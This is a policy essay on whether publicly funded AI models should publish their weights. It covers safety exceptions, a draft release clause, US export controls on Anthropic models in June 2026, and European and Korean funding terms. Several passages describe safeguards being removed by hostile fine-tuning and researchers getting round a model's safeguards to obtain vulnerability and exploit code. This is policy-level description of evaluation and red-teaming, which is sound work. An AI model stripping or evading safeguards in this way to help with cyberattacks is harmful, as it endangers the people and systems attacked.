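Tests may also understate what a model can do after fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant safeguards survived only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders attacked them. Even if safeguards resisted thousands of steps, an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers can also vary the training data and settings, merge models or prune them. Testers have no standard set of attacks to try, so a model that withstands the ones they choose may still be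 vulnerable to others.

Current testing of open-weight models falls well short of even an imperfect standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's criteria for testing open models, and most met none.

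Better tests are possible, though. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its open model Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that those versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks. Four outside organisations also tested the model. But training a model to comply mostly reveals skills it already has. It is less useful for judging what a well-funded team could add, so there is good reason to leave a margin of safety below the threshold.

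A small public team may not be able to do any of this, since a serious testing programme could take a noticeable share of a budget like Amália's. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) favours the less burdensome of two equally effective tests, but describes how to determine which tests are equally effective as an open research problem. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks for models well below the frontier, which would include most national models so far.

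Government testers could assess a stronger model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A country without such an institute would have to give its unreleased weights to another government, which is awkward for a project meant to increase its independence. Either way, the grant should include money for testing.

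Advocates of open release should worry most that a safety exception could become an excuse for commercial secrecy. Companies build some national models and may prefer not to hand the weights to competitors. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he cited risks and wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". An outsider can't tell from such a statement whether the reason is danger or competition. Nobel and colleagues leave open whether Meta's commitment will last.

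One proposal is for regulators to treat "openwashing", claiming the benefits of openness while withholding critical components, as a deceptive trade practice. That would cover a developer who calls a closed model open, but not one who openly withholds a model and cites safety as the reason. To address the second case, a funder has to take the release decision away from the developer and publish the reasons for it.

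### What a narrow safety exception would have to say

Under the Swiss rule on publishing government software, an office that wants to withhold code decides for itself whether it may. The draft clause below tries to avoid that problem. It is an illustration that no funder uses, and its time limits are rough guesses.

Published weights cannot be recalled, so a risk assessment should come before release. The grant would require the recipient to publish the model's final weights within 60 days of completing training unless an assessor orders a hold. The grant would name the assessor, a testing body independent of the recipient and the funder. The recipient would give it full access to the weights, and the funder would pay for the tests. The assessor would decide within 30 days of receiving the weights. It could order a hold only if a copy of the model, fine-tuned to remove refusals and strengthen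 the relevant skills, gave substantially more help with a large cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon than the best model already available for download. Commercial value and reputation would not be grounds for a hold. A hold would end after 90 days unless the assessor repeated the tests and renewed it. During a hold, the recipient would offer access to vetted security teams and researchers if the assessor considered this safe, and would publish all other components except those that would help others reproduce the hazardous capability. The recipient or any member of the public could appeal to a panel independent of the assessor, the recipient and the funder. The panel would decide within 30 days, and the hold would continue in the meantime. If the assessor missed a deadline for its first decision, the panel would decide instead. Within 14 days of each decision, the assessor would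 publish its tests, baseline, results and reasons. It could omit details that would help an attacker, but would have to show them to the panel.

The trigger is deliberately narrow, but "substantially" still leaves the assessor a lot of discretion. A funder could replace the word with a margin on named tests, but developers might then train their models to stay just under it. The 30 days allowed for a first decision are slightly more than CAISI spent on GLM-5.2.

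None of the tier proposals includes a way to appeal a hold on releasing a model's weights. The draft lets any member of the public appeal, because a funding recipient that is happy to keep its weights private has no reason to challenge a hold.

The 90-day limit will probably be the most disputed provision. If the assessor fails to renew a hold, through neglect or lack of money, the recipient must publish the weights, and nobody can undo that. Keeping each hold in place until the assessor lifts it would prevent an accidental release, but it would also let an assessor keep a publicly funded model closed indefinitely by doing nothing. The draft accepts the risk of accidental release to avoid indefinite closure, and a funder more worried about misuse than secrecy would reasonably choose the opposite.

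## The case for keeping the strongest state-funded models closed

Under the draft clause, a hold lasts only while a model is dangerous. Some people want the state to keep its strongest models closed for much longer. They worry about misuse, but they also think a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in the world, is too valuable to give away. They don't object to publishing ordinary national models.

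### The strategic-asset argument

The argument starts from how much a frontier model matters to a country. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and deputy prime minister, wrote in September 2026 that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*).

Much of that advantage depends on rivals not having the same model. Suppose a state owns a model that finds software flaws better than any other. Its agencies can use it to repair the country's networks before anyone attacks them. If the state publishes the weights, a rival's intelligence service can start looking for the same flaws that evening, without having paid to train the model.

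A state that keeps the weights closed can also earn money from the model by selling access or owning shares in the company that sells it. If the weights were released, hosts would compete to offer the model. Supporters of public AI welcome that competition, but it would reduce the revenue of a treasury that had invested billions.

A government guarding a model as an asset asks whether the model is ahead of what its rivals have. This test differs from the one in a risk assessment, so the government might withhold a model that had passed every safety test.

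The argument also has a limit, because closing a model protects nothing that rivals can already download or build cheaply. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimates that Motif, a Korean startup with fewer than 30 people, spent about $15 million on computing to train what it calls the best open model from outside China. By contrast, Bae put the cost of hardware for a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos at about 3.5 trillion won, or $2.37 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. A rival would save a great deal by getting a Mythos-class model for free but very little by getting most national models that way, so the argument covers few, if any, of the national models released so far.

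### What the United States restricted in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States treated two commercial models much as this argument recommends. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

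On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

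Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models.

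A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that they included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records the same start and end dates. Some foreign partners may have waited longer for Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access beyond the approved American organisations when the controls ended.

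The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the restrictions cut allies off from help they could have got from a model downloaded from China. Mythos 5's full abilities would have been the stronger reason for controls, since Anthropic ranks them above those of any other model for finding and exploiting flaws.

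Foreign governments worried about the legal theory for longer than they worried about the outage. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote access through an API as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The problem therefore extended beyond Anthropic.

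### The reaction in South Korea

South Korea lost access it was already using. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom belonged to Project Glasswing, and the government had access through the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Choi Byungho, a professor at Korea University, told the newspaper that Washington would probably use AI models as bargaining chips.

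The restrictions also helped the ministry's existing project to build Korean foundation models. Some people had doubted the project because good foreign models were available, but a ministry official said in Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* that the atmosphere had become more positive. In October, after the controls had ended, 김 (2026), in *[김경진의 AI전략노트]〈38〉AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다*, still concluded that a single American decision could cut off an ally's access at any time.

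South Korea's turn towards frontier models began before the June restrictions, so the restrictions did not cause it. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung dates the rethink to April, when Anthropic unveiled an early version of Mythos. In 이 (2026), *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, he says the ministry consulted companies and experts from then until mid-June, and they agreed that Mythos had changed the scale of the competition. Most of that consultation took place before the order of 12 June. The model's abilities prompted the review, and the loss of access probably made the review's conclusions easier to defend.

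Bae said at a press conference on 20 July that governments would increasingly try to control frontier models, adding, "They're almost like nuclear weapons." He also said that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China might eventually do the same.

Bae was predicting how governments would behave, and he did not say that South Korea should keep its own models closed. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose. Model weights can be copied with a download, without the fissile material and factory needed to copy a warhead, which strengthens the case for guarding them. But a model is worth little until people use it, whereas a warhead can serve its owner without being launched, and Bae wants Korean industry to use AI widely.

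### A frontier programme with state equity

At that press conference Bae said nobody had yet decided on an investment of the size he wanted. By 1 September the investment was in the government's budget proposal. The proposal includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin-class chips and 0.8 trillion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. These total 4.65 trillion won, which is probably why some reports put the programme's cost at 4.6 trillion and others at 4.7 trillion (about $3.5 billion).

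The state intends to provide this money as equity, so it would own part of the company or venture that builds the model. Ryu told reporters on 2 October that private investors should match the state's money, and that the country needed a competitive model as a national security and strategic asset, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

Bae later said the ministry had first considered giving the work to the two winners of the foundation-model project. But that project provides about 1,000 chips per company and the new programme would provide at least 10,000, so he expected accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore switched to an open call and replaced grants with equity, as 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

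Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. It kept AI spending at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for the frontier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). The ministry hopes to choose the recipient as early as February 2027.

Whether closure would make sense depends heavily on the programme's target. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and said South Korea could aim to come close to China's best open models. Three days later, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) described the goal as surpassing them. If the Korean model only comes close, keeping it closed would deny rivals very little, since they could download a Chinese model at least as good. The strategic-asset argument would apply only if the programme beat Ryu's estimate.

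### South Korea has not set a release policy

The government has not chosen a developer for the frontier model or announced whether it will publish the weights, sell access to them or reserve them for Korean users. In October Ryu said the selection criteria were still undecided and that the ministry had not seriously examined whether to admit foreign investors. Later that month Bae said the ministry was still discussing whether to set up a special-purpose company.

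Calling a frontier model an asset does not settle whether it should stay closed, because a country may value the model mainly for the engineers, chips and experience it gains by building one, and it keeps these after publishing the weights. Publication can also bring influence. Bae himself was troubled that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and a widely adopted Korean model could give South Korea some of the same influence.

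The switch to equity changes the incentives. A ministry that gives a grant loses no money when the recipient publishes the result, but a shareholder might, and the private investors will expect a return. But publishing the weights doesn't have to mean giving up the revenue. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, publishes the model but requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Kan and colleagues. The first real evidence of South Korea's intentions will probably come from the call for proposals and the shareholders' agreement.

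Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers in the foundation-model project worried that foreign investors might take Motif's technology overseas. They find this puzzling, because the competition requires teams to open-source their technical components. The worry makes more sense if the reviewers were thinking of the staff and their know-how, which can't be open-sourced.

### Objections and replies

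A closed national model concentrates control. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, objected that the state's 5 trillion won and an expected 11 trillion from private investors would create a 16-trillion-won company with a monopolistic privilege. Bae replied that the company would be chosen through an open call. An open call makes the selection fairer, but it doesn't limit the company's power once it has the only copy of the weights.

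A better reply from defenders of closure is that the state could use its shares to guarantee Korean firms equal access at a reasonable price, whereas it has no such leverage over Anthropic. But a newspaper or university in Seoul would then depend on its own government's goodwill, and the June order showed how quickly a government can withdraw access without publishing its reasons.

Outside scrutiny is another difficulty. When Park asked how the programme came about, Bae said officials had kept minutes of some meetings but not others. The finance authorities also opposed releasing the draft budget, though Bae said Park's office could inspect it. A state that owns a model, profits from it and decides who may examine it has good reasons not to look for embarrassing flaws.

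Closed models also get tested. Amazon's researchers found the problem with Fable 5 without having its weights, and American and British government testers had examined its safeguards before release. This argument is fair for a commercial product with very many users, but much weaker for a model that only a few ministries may use, because no outsider would come across its flaws by accident. A government that wanted to keep such a model closed would have to invite independent testers and let them publish their findings.

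The model might also find few users. Organisations that chose a Chinese open-weight model so that they could run it themselves would have little reason to switch to a closed Korean one of similar quality. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University argues that the government must become the first customer of Korean AI companies so that they can build up a record of sales. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University is more optimistic. He told Lee (2026), for *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that companies and public bodies would probably prefer a successful frontier model to the ones from the existing project. That seems right if the model is clearly better than the free alternatives.

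Supporters can also point out that a model for defending government networks needs only a few users. But they then give up most of the financial case for keeping it closed, since a few agencies won't repay 4.7 trillion won.

### The same shock as a reason for openness

Others drew nearly the opposite lesson from June, because it supported the sovereignty argument for having a downloaded copy. Kan and colleagues present open models as the natural answer to dependence on American companies. They consider that answer incomplete, since licences are becoming more restrictive and a company that publishes its models today may stop. They conclude that only training a model on one's own chips fully solves the problem.

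Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also campaigned for open-weight models, arguing that they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Kan and colleagues point out that Nvidia needs customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and a few cloud companies, so it gains whenever a country decides to build or run its own model. This interest helps explain Huang's campaign, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

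South Korea and perhaps a dozen other countries can train a frontier model. All other countries have to rely on someone else's, and a closed Korean model would only give them another foreign supplier that could cut them off. A government's view of the June restrictions may therefore depend on whether it expects to supply frontier models or keep relying on others'.

### Where the three positions part

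People who hold the three positions agree on more than it may seem. Most of them would publish a weak model and would hesitate over one that could design a weapon. They part on these questions:

- What do laws, grants and programme rules really require? If most openness is voluntary, a government could close its next model without breaking any promise, and people who think the public is owed the weights still have to win the rule they want.
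- Who can withhold a finished model? It could be the university that trained it, the ministry that paid, a company's shareholders or a security agency, and they would have very different reasons.
- Do licences and gated downloads limit who ends up with the weights? If they do, there is a workable compromise between publishing a model and locking it away.
- How much risk does a national model add when better open-weight models are already available? If the answer is almost none, closing it costs the public something and protects nobody.
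- What can a government not undo? Release is permanent, but a long delay may also do lasting damage if users have meanwhile committed themselves to a foreign system.
- How do states behave under pressure? The United States imposed its June controls three days after the models came out and dropped them 18 days later. A promise of openness that a government made about a weak model may not survive a strong one.

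## What European funding terms require

European funding terms range from guidance that only recommends sharing a model's weights to a grant that lists them among the things the recipient must produce. The best-known national models are already public and mostly come under the looser terms. The stricter terms apply to two EU projects still in progress.

### A grant that lists the weights as a deliverable

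The firmest wording comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for building and deploying digital technology. In February 2024 the European Commission offered 25 million euros from the fund for one open-source language model covering all the EU's official languages. The call document, EU Grants' *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), states that "all relevant components of such model benefitting from this action will be made available". It names anonymised training datasets, algorithms and model weights, and lists all three again as deliverables.

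OpenEuroLLM very probably won this money. The Commission wanted a consortium from at least three countries and planned to sign the grant in February 2025. It also suggested that an EDIC, a legal body that several member states form to run digital infrastructure, could license the finished model to users. One such body, ALT-EDIC, is an OpenEuroLLM partner. *Open Euro LLM*, an announcement from LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland that the project uses, describes a group of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague.

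Because of "security concerns", the call then restricts who would get the weights. A European entity free of foreign control would license the model and its components to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions". ERRIN's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, a copy of the same topic from the Commission's funding portal, omits "meeting the necessary conditions", so it is unclear whether users would have to show anything beyond being European. Under either wording, the grant requires the developers to make the weights available in Europe, but not to publish them.

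Restricting the model to Europeans seems hard to reconcile with the open licence that the call also demands. An open licence normally lets each recipient pass copies on, so a company in Madrid could post the model on Hugging Face, and someone in Texas or Shenzhen could lawfully download it. Unless the licence forbade redistribution, in which case few people would call it open, the restriction would soon stop working.

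OpenEuroLLM has publicly promised to give easy access to its models and to share its tools, training recipes and intermediate results. That goes further than the call's wording, and the Commission might have grounds to object, because the programme's security restrictions apply to this topic. They require recipients to exploit the results first in eligible countries, which are the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and any associated country that passes a security assessment. They also limit "transfers and licensing". An annex describes these limits more narrowly, as covering only transfers and *exclusive* licensing. The annex's version would not restrict a public download under an open licence, because such a licence is non-exclusive, but the broader version might require the consortium to ask the Commission first. The signed grant agreement would have to settle the point.

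The call has separate rules for classified information. A recipient needs the Commission's written approval before disclosing any to outsiders, and has to return it or keep protecting it after the grant ends. The Commission can also add security conditions, such as a limit on the level of detail. But these rules apply only if somebody has classified the information, regardless of what a model can do. A team that trained a very capable hacking model on public text would have nothing classified to protect unless a government classified the model. The call asks for "validation of the safety of the deployable model", but it doesn't set a result that the model must reach or provide for withholding a model that fails.

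The penalty for breaking the grant's terms is financial. The Commission normally pays about 80% of the grant near the start, and at the end it can reduce the total for a breach and recover any overpayment. This gives it some leverage over universities and small companies. However, the grant covers only half of a participant's costs, or three quarters for small and medium-sized companies. A company that paid the other half could fairly object to the argument that the public bought the model, though much of the rest of OpenEuroLLM's money presumably comes from public universities.

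### Two competitions for supercomputer time

The EU has also run two competitions in which the main prize was time on its supercomputers. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project, organised both competitions with the Commission and EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run these machines. The release terms changed a lot between the two.

The Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened in November 2023, required winners to release their models "under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings", according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* from CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. LUMI states the term more loosely, saying that winners "are expected to" do this. AI4Europe's summary for applicants, *Large AI Grand Challenge*, covers eligibility and prizes but doesn't mention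 release.

The word "or" makes this a weak term. A company could write a paper about its model, keep the weights and still comply. A company that did release its weights could forbid commercial use, though programmers do not count a licence with that restriction as open source. The term makes more sense as a deal with small companies that needed something to sell afterwards. Unbabel and Tilde sell translation, and Lingua Custodia sells language tools to the finance industry. Each winner received only 250,000 euros in cash, although the two million GPU hours that came with it would have cost far more on the open market.

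The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched on 13 February 2026, made open weights mandatory. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts one of the supercomputers, lists benchmarks the model "must meet". One is compliance with the EU's AI Act and with the principles of open science, which here include "open weights and architecture".

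| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | February 2026 |
| Entrants | Single small or medium-sized companies in the EU | EU-controlled companies, with academic partners if they wished |
| Minimum size | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Winners | Lingua Custodia, Textgain, Tilde, Unbabel; later Multiverse Computing | EUROPA |
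| Computing time | 8 million GPU hours among the first four; 800,000 hours for the fifth | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |
| Release term | Non-commercial licence or published findings | Open weights and architecture |
| Sources | CORDIS, AI4Europe | Cineca |

Other announcements of the second competition state the duty less firmly. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the challenge as "expected to deliver open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. DIGITAL SME, an association of small digital companies, lists a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models" among the eligibility criteria in its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. EuroHPC JU (2026), which supplies the computing time, announced the competition without mentioning openness. The duty still looks real, since a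 bidder that refused to open its weights would have failed the criteria, but such criteria are easier to enforce before the award than after it.

None of these announcements mentions a security exception. The full terms are in a Guide for Applicants, so any exception would have to be there or in the agreement with the winner. The only safety condition in the announced terms is compliance with the AI Act, which has its own enforcement powers. The lack of an announced exception matters more here than for most national models because the organisers wanted a system that could "outperform current global state-of-the-art systems". If the guide contains no exception, then before anyone could test the model, the Commission promised to release its weights, which supporters of risk assessment say a funder shouldn't do.

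The change between the competitions was probably political. In 2023 the aim was to help small companies build competitive models. By 2026 the Commission wanted a European alternative to American and Chinese models, and one that only a single company could run would have done little to reduce dependence on them.

### EUROPA, the model due in 2027

On 19 June 2026, about a month late, the Commission chose EUROPA as the only winner. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026) says that the model "will be openly available" and will cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius, leads the consortium, whose partners include two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

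The project was not a response to the American controls that had cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models a week earlier, though the timing made it look like one. The competition had opened in February, and bids had closed in April. The controls did make the case for the project easier to explain, as they did for South Korea's programme.

Sharka soon promised more than the competition required. He told Reuters that Domyn would release the model within a year, train it from scratch, and make it fully open-source and reproducible, so that companies and governments could run it on their own machines for free. *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* (Marchandon) also reports that Domyn was seeking training data from institutions and expected its first agreements with governments within weeks.

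Domyn's chief executive, Sharka, promised a "reproducible" model, which amounts to a fully open one. The competition's announced terms cover only the weights and the architecture (the model's design), so an open-weight model would satisfy them. If Domyn published only the weights, it would break Sharka's promise but probably not the competition's rules.

The data agreements could make the larger promise difficult to keep. Domyn wants government text because web crawlers can't reach it, but some of it will be confidential or personal. Domyn could describe this material without publishing it, as Japan's LLM-jp group does with text it isn't allowed to redistribute, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the dataset from a description of files that only a ministry has. Governments might also worry that the weights could reveal some of this text, because language models sometimes memorise passages of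 their training data.

Domyn has financial reasons to keep some things closed. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90% of it as debt, to expand its supercomputer, Colosseum. Lenders expect repayment whether or not the model is popular. Domyn wants to reach 1 billion euros in revenue within three years, up from annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions. Its announcement of the award (Domyn, 2026) describes the company as a supplier of "proprietary, fully governable solutions".

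An open model needn't hurt Domyn's business of selling to banks, insurers, defence contractors and governments that want to own a model rather than rent one. Domyn can give them a free model and charge for adapting it to their data. If the free model were widely used, it would also advertise this service. Domyn's earlier models, including the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large, are available as ready-to-run packages through Nvidia, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

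The bigger loophole is probably the word "weights". A developer of a large model produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and one or more versions trained further to follow instructions, write code or act as an agent. Each has its own weights, and the announced terms don't specify which set the winner must publish. Domyn could release the base model, keep a much more useful version for paying customers and still claim to have opened its weights. It could also train the successor on Colosseum, where no EuroHPC terms would apply. The choice of version affects both what the public gets for its computing time and safety. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, for example, came entirely from this later training. A funder that wants the finished model has to ask explicitly for the final weights.

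Domyn has used public computing time to produce a model. In July 2025 it received 5 million node hours (a node is one server) over six months on the Leonardo supercomputer for a small model that EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge* describes as open source. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that Domyn released the model on 20 October 2026, and that it has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

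At the end of October, EUROPA was still in development. 葉 gives its planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its release date as 2027, under an open-source licence. Sharka named two obstacles: Europe needs to invest more, and European companies need to be persuaded to use European systems. The model probably won't be near the frontier when it arrives, because size alone doesn't make a model capable and the frontier will have moved by then. The missing security exception will matter if the Commission gets the model it asked for, but not much if EUROPA trails the corporate open-weight models.

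### "As open as possible, as closed as necessary"

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has funded projects such as TrustLLM and HPLT, which work on European language models and the data for them. Its legal basis, *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), sets dissemination rules for all research fields. People sometimes cite these rules as proof that EU-funded models must be open. The European Research Executive Agency's *Open science in Horizon Europe* describes open science as mandatory.

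*Open Science Horizon Europe quick guide* (2022) lists open access as mandatory for peer-reviewed publications and, with exceptions, for research data, under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Open access is only "recommended" for "software, models, algorithms, workflows etc." Because the guide lists models separately from data, it avoids the uncertainty in Swiss law about which of the two a weights file is. Horizon Europe treats the file as a model and does not require its developers to release it.

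The principle sensibly makes openness the starting point and has projects justify each departure from it, but it gives little guidance on dangerous models because it doesn't define "necessary". A chemist with a patent application and a lab with a hazardous model could both rely on it to withhold their work. Supporters of all three positions on national models could adopt the phrase without changing their views.

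Projects may have an indirect duty to share weights, though the argument for one has weaknesses. Projects must take measures that let others reproduce and validate their results, and OECD's *Horizon Europe open science requirements* adds that researchers should deposit the outputs, tools or instruments needed to validate a publication's conclusions. On a broad reading, a team that publishes a paper reporting that its model outperforms all others in Latvian would have to release the weights, because nobody can check the claim without access to the model. But a reviewer could test a hosted copy just as well, and a team that published no paper would have no such duty. It would also be strange for a rule about validating papers to compel a release that the same programme only recommends.

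A Horizon call can add requirements to the general rules. Unless the call requires the release of weights, a developer that withholds them goes against a recommendation but breaches no obligation, so the Commission cannot penalize it for this.

### Spain, Portugal, Switzerland, Sweden and the United Kingdom

The openness of Europe's national models has so far depended little on such terms. Spain's ALIA and Portugal's Amália both used money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and both are free to download. Unlike a research grant, the recovery fund pays governments for reaching agreed milestones, and the governments then fund the projects. If an open release were one of those milestones, the Commission could withhold money from the Spanish or Portuguese government, but it would have no direct claim on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or the Portuguese universities.

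The release of both models is best described as stated policy, since neither team mentions a duty to publish. Both teams publicly present their models as open, and reversing that would embarrass either government. A ministry may well have put a release clause in its agreement with the developers, but it could also agree to remove it.

Apertus is a similar case with better legal documentation. The research exemption in Swiss law almost certainly leaves the release decision to ETH Zurich and EPFL, so release is again a stated policy, set here by the universities themselves. They could keep the next version closed without parliament changing the law.

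Sweden's GPT-SW3 is the weakest case for a funding requirement to release the weights. For months, people had to apply for access to them. This would have been a breach if the money from Vinnova, the innovation agency, had come with a duty to publish at once, but nothing suggests that anyone treated it as one. The researchers seem to have followed the custom of their field, first restricting access and then widening it, under a licence they wrote themselves. That custom can last among academics, who build careers on work that others can use, but it would be much less durable if a company developed the next model.

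Britain's stated policy is to favour developers who already publish their work when choosing whom to support. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source AI developers access to computers, as Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. Choosing these developers makes open models more likely, but it doesn't oblige them to release the models they train with publicly funded computing time. Each award would need a term requiring release, and that term should be written before the first recipient builds something valuable.

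### Who could enforce a release

Of the six European projects here, only OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA come under published terms that call for handing over weights, and both projects are still in progress. ALIA, Amália, Apertus and GPT-SW3 are already public, but no published term required their release. The record of openness that Europeans point to therefore mostly reflects choices by developers and ministries, and it is poor evidence of what they would do with a stronger model.

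Any duty to release a model's weights is owed to the funder. If the members of OpenEuroLLM breached such a duty, the Commission could cut their grant. A school in Riga that had planned to use the model isn't a party to the grant agreement and would have no obvious way to insist on release. The Commission could also decide not to enforce the duty, most likely because it had come to share the developers' worries about the model. Even an enforceable clause therefore protects the public only while the funder wants the model released.

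EUROPA's award is harder to take back than a cash grant because supercomputer time can't be returned. EuroHPC could stop the allocation if it learned during the year that Domyn meant to keep the model closed. But Domyn will have the strongest reason to withhold the weights after training, if the model turns out well, and by then it will have used the computing time. The Commission could demand compensation if the award agreement provides for it, though a company that has raised over a billion dollars might be willing to pay to keep a frontier model closed. The Commission's best remaining leverage would be over future awards, since Domyn has won public computing time at least twice and will presumably want more.

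## What Asian and Gulf programmes require

In South Korea, companies competed for state support partly on how open their models would be. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It promised them a combined 200 billion won in support. The consortia had proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The title of The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* suggests that these policies helped them win.

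A bidder that refused to open its weights would have failed in EUROPA's competition, whereas a Korean bidder with a cautious release policy could presumably have made up the points with better engineering. Once a Korean team had won, its proposal probably became part of its agreement with the ministry. Kan and colleagues write that the project requires teams to open-source their technical components, which supports that reading, though "components" might not include the final weights.

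In December 2025 the ministry said it would release the models in stages as open source, so that other Korean businesses could build on them. The Asia Business Daily reports that President Lee Jae-myung asked at the briefing whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or sovereign AI itself. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answered that the ministry wanted a sovereign model and would base public services on it. Publishing the weights would cost less than running these services, which he said would start with university students and vulnerable groups because unrestricted access for everyone would cost too much.

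### "Sovereign" is about building and "open" is about sharing

In the Korean project, "sovereign" refers to how a team builds a model and "open" refers to how it shares the result, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

For a model to count as sovereign, its team must train all of it from scratch, using its own architecture, data and training process. The team may use open-source tools, but it must initialise the weights afresh rather than start from another developer's trained model. No outside licence may limit control over the resulting model.

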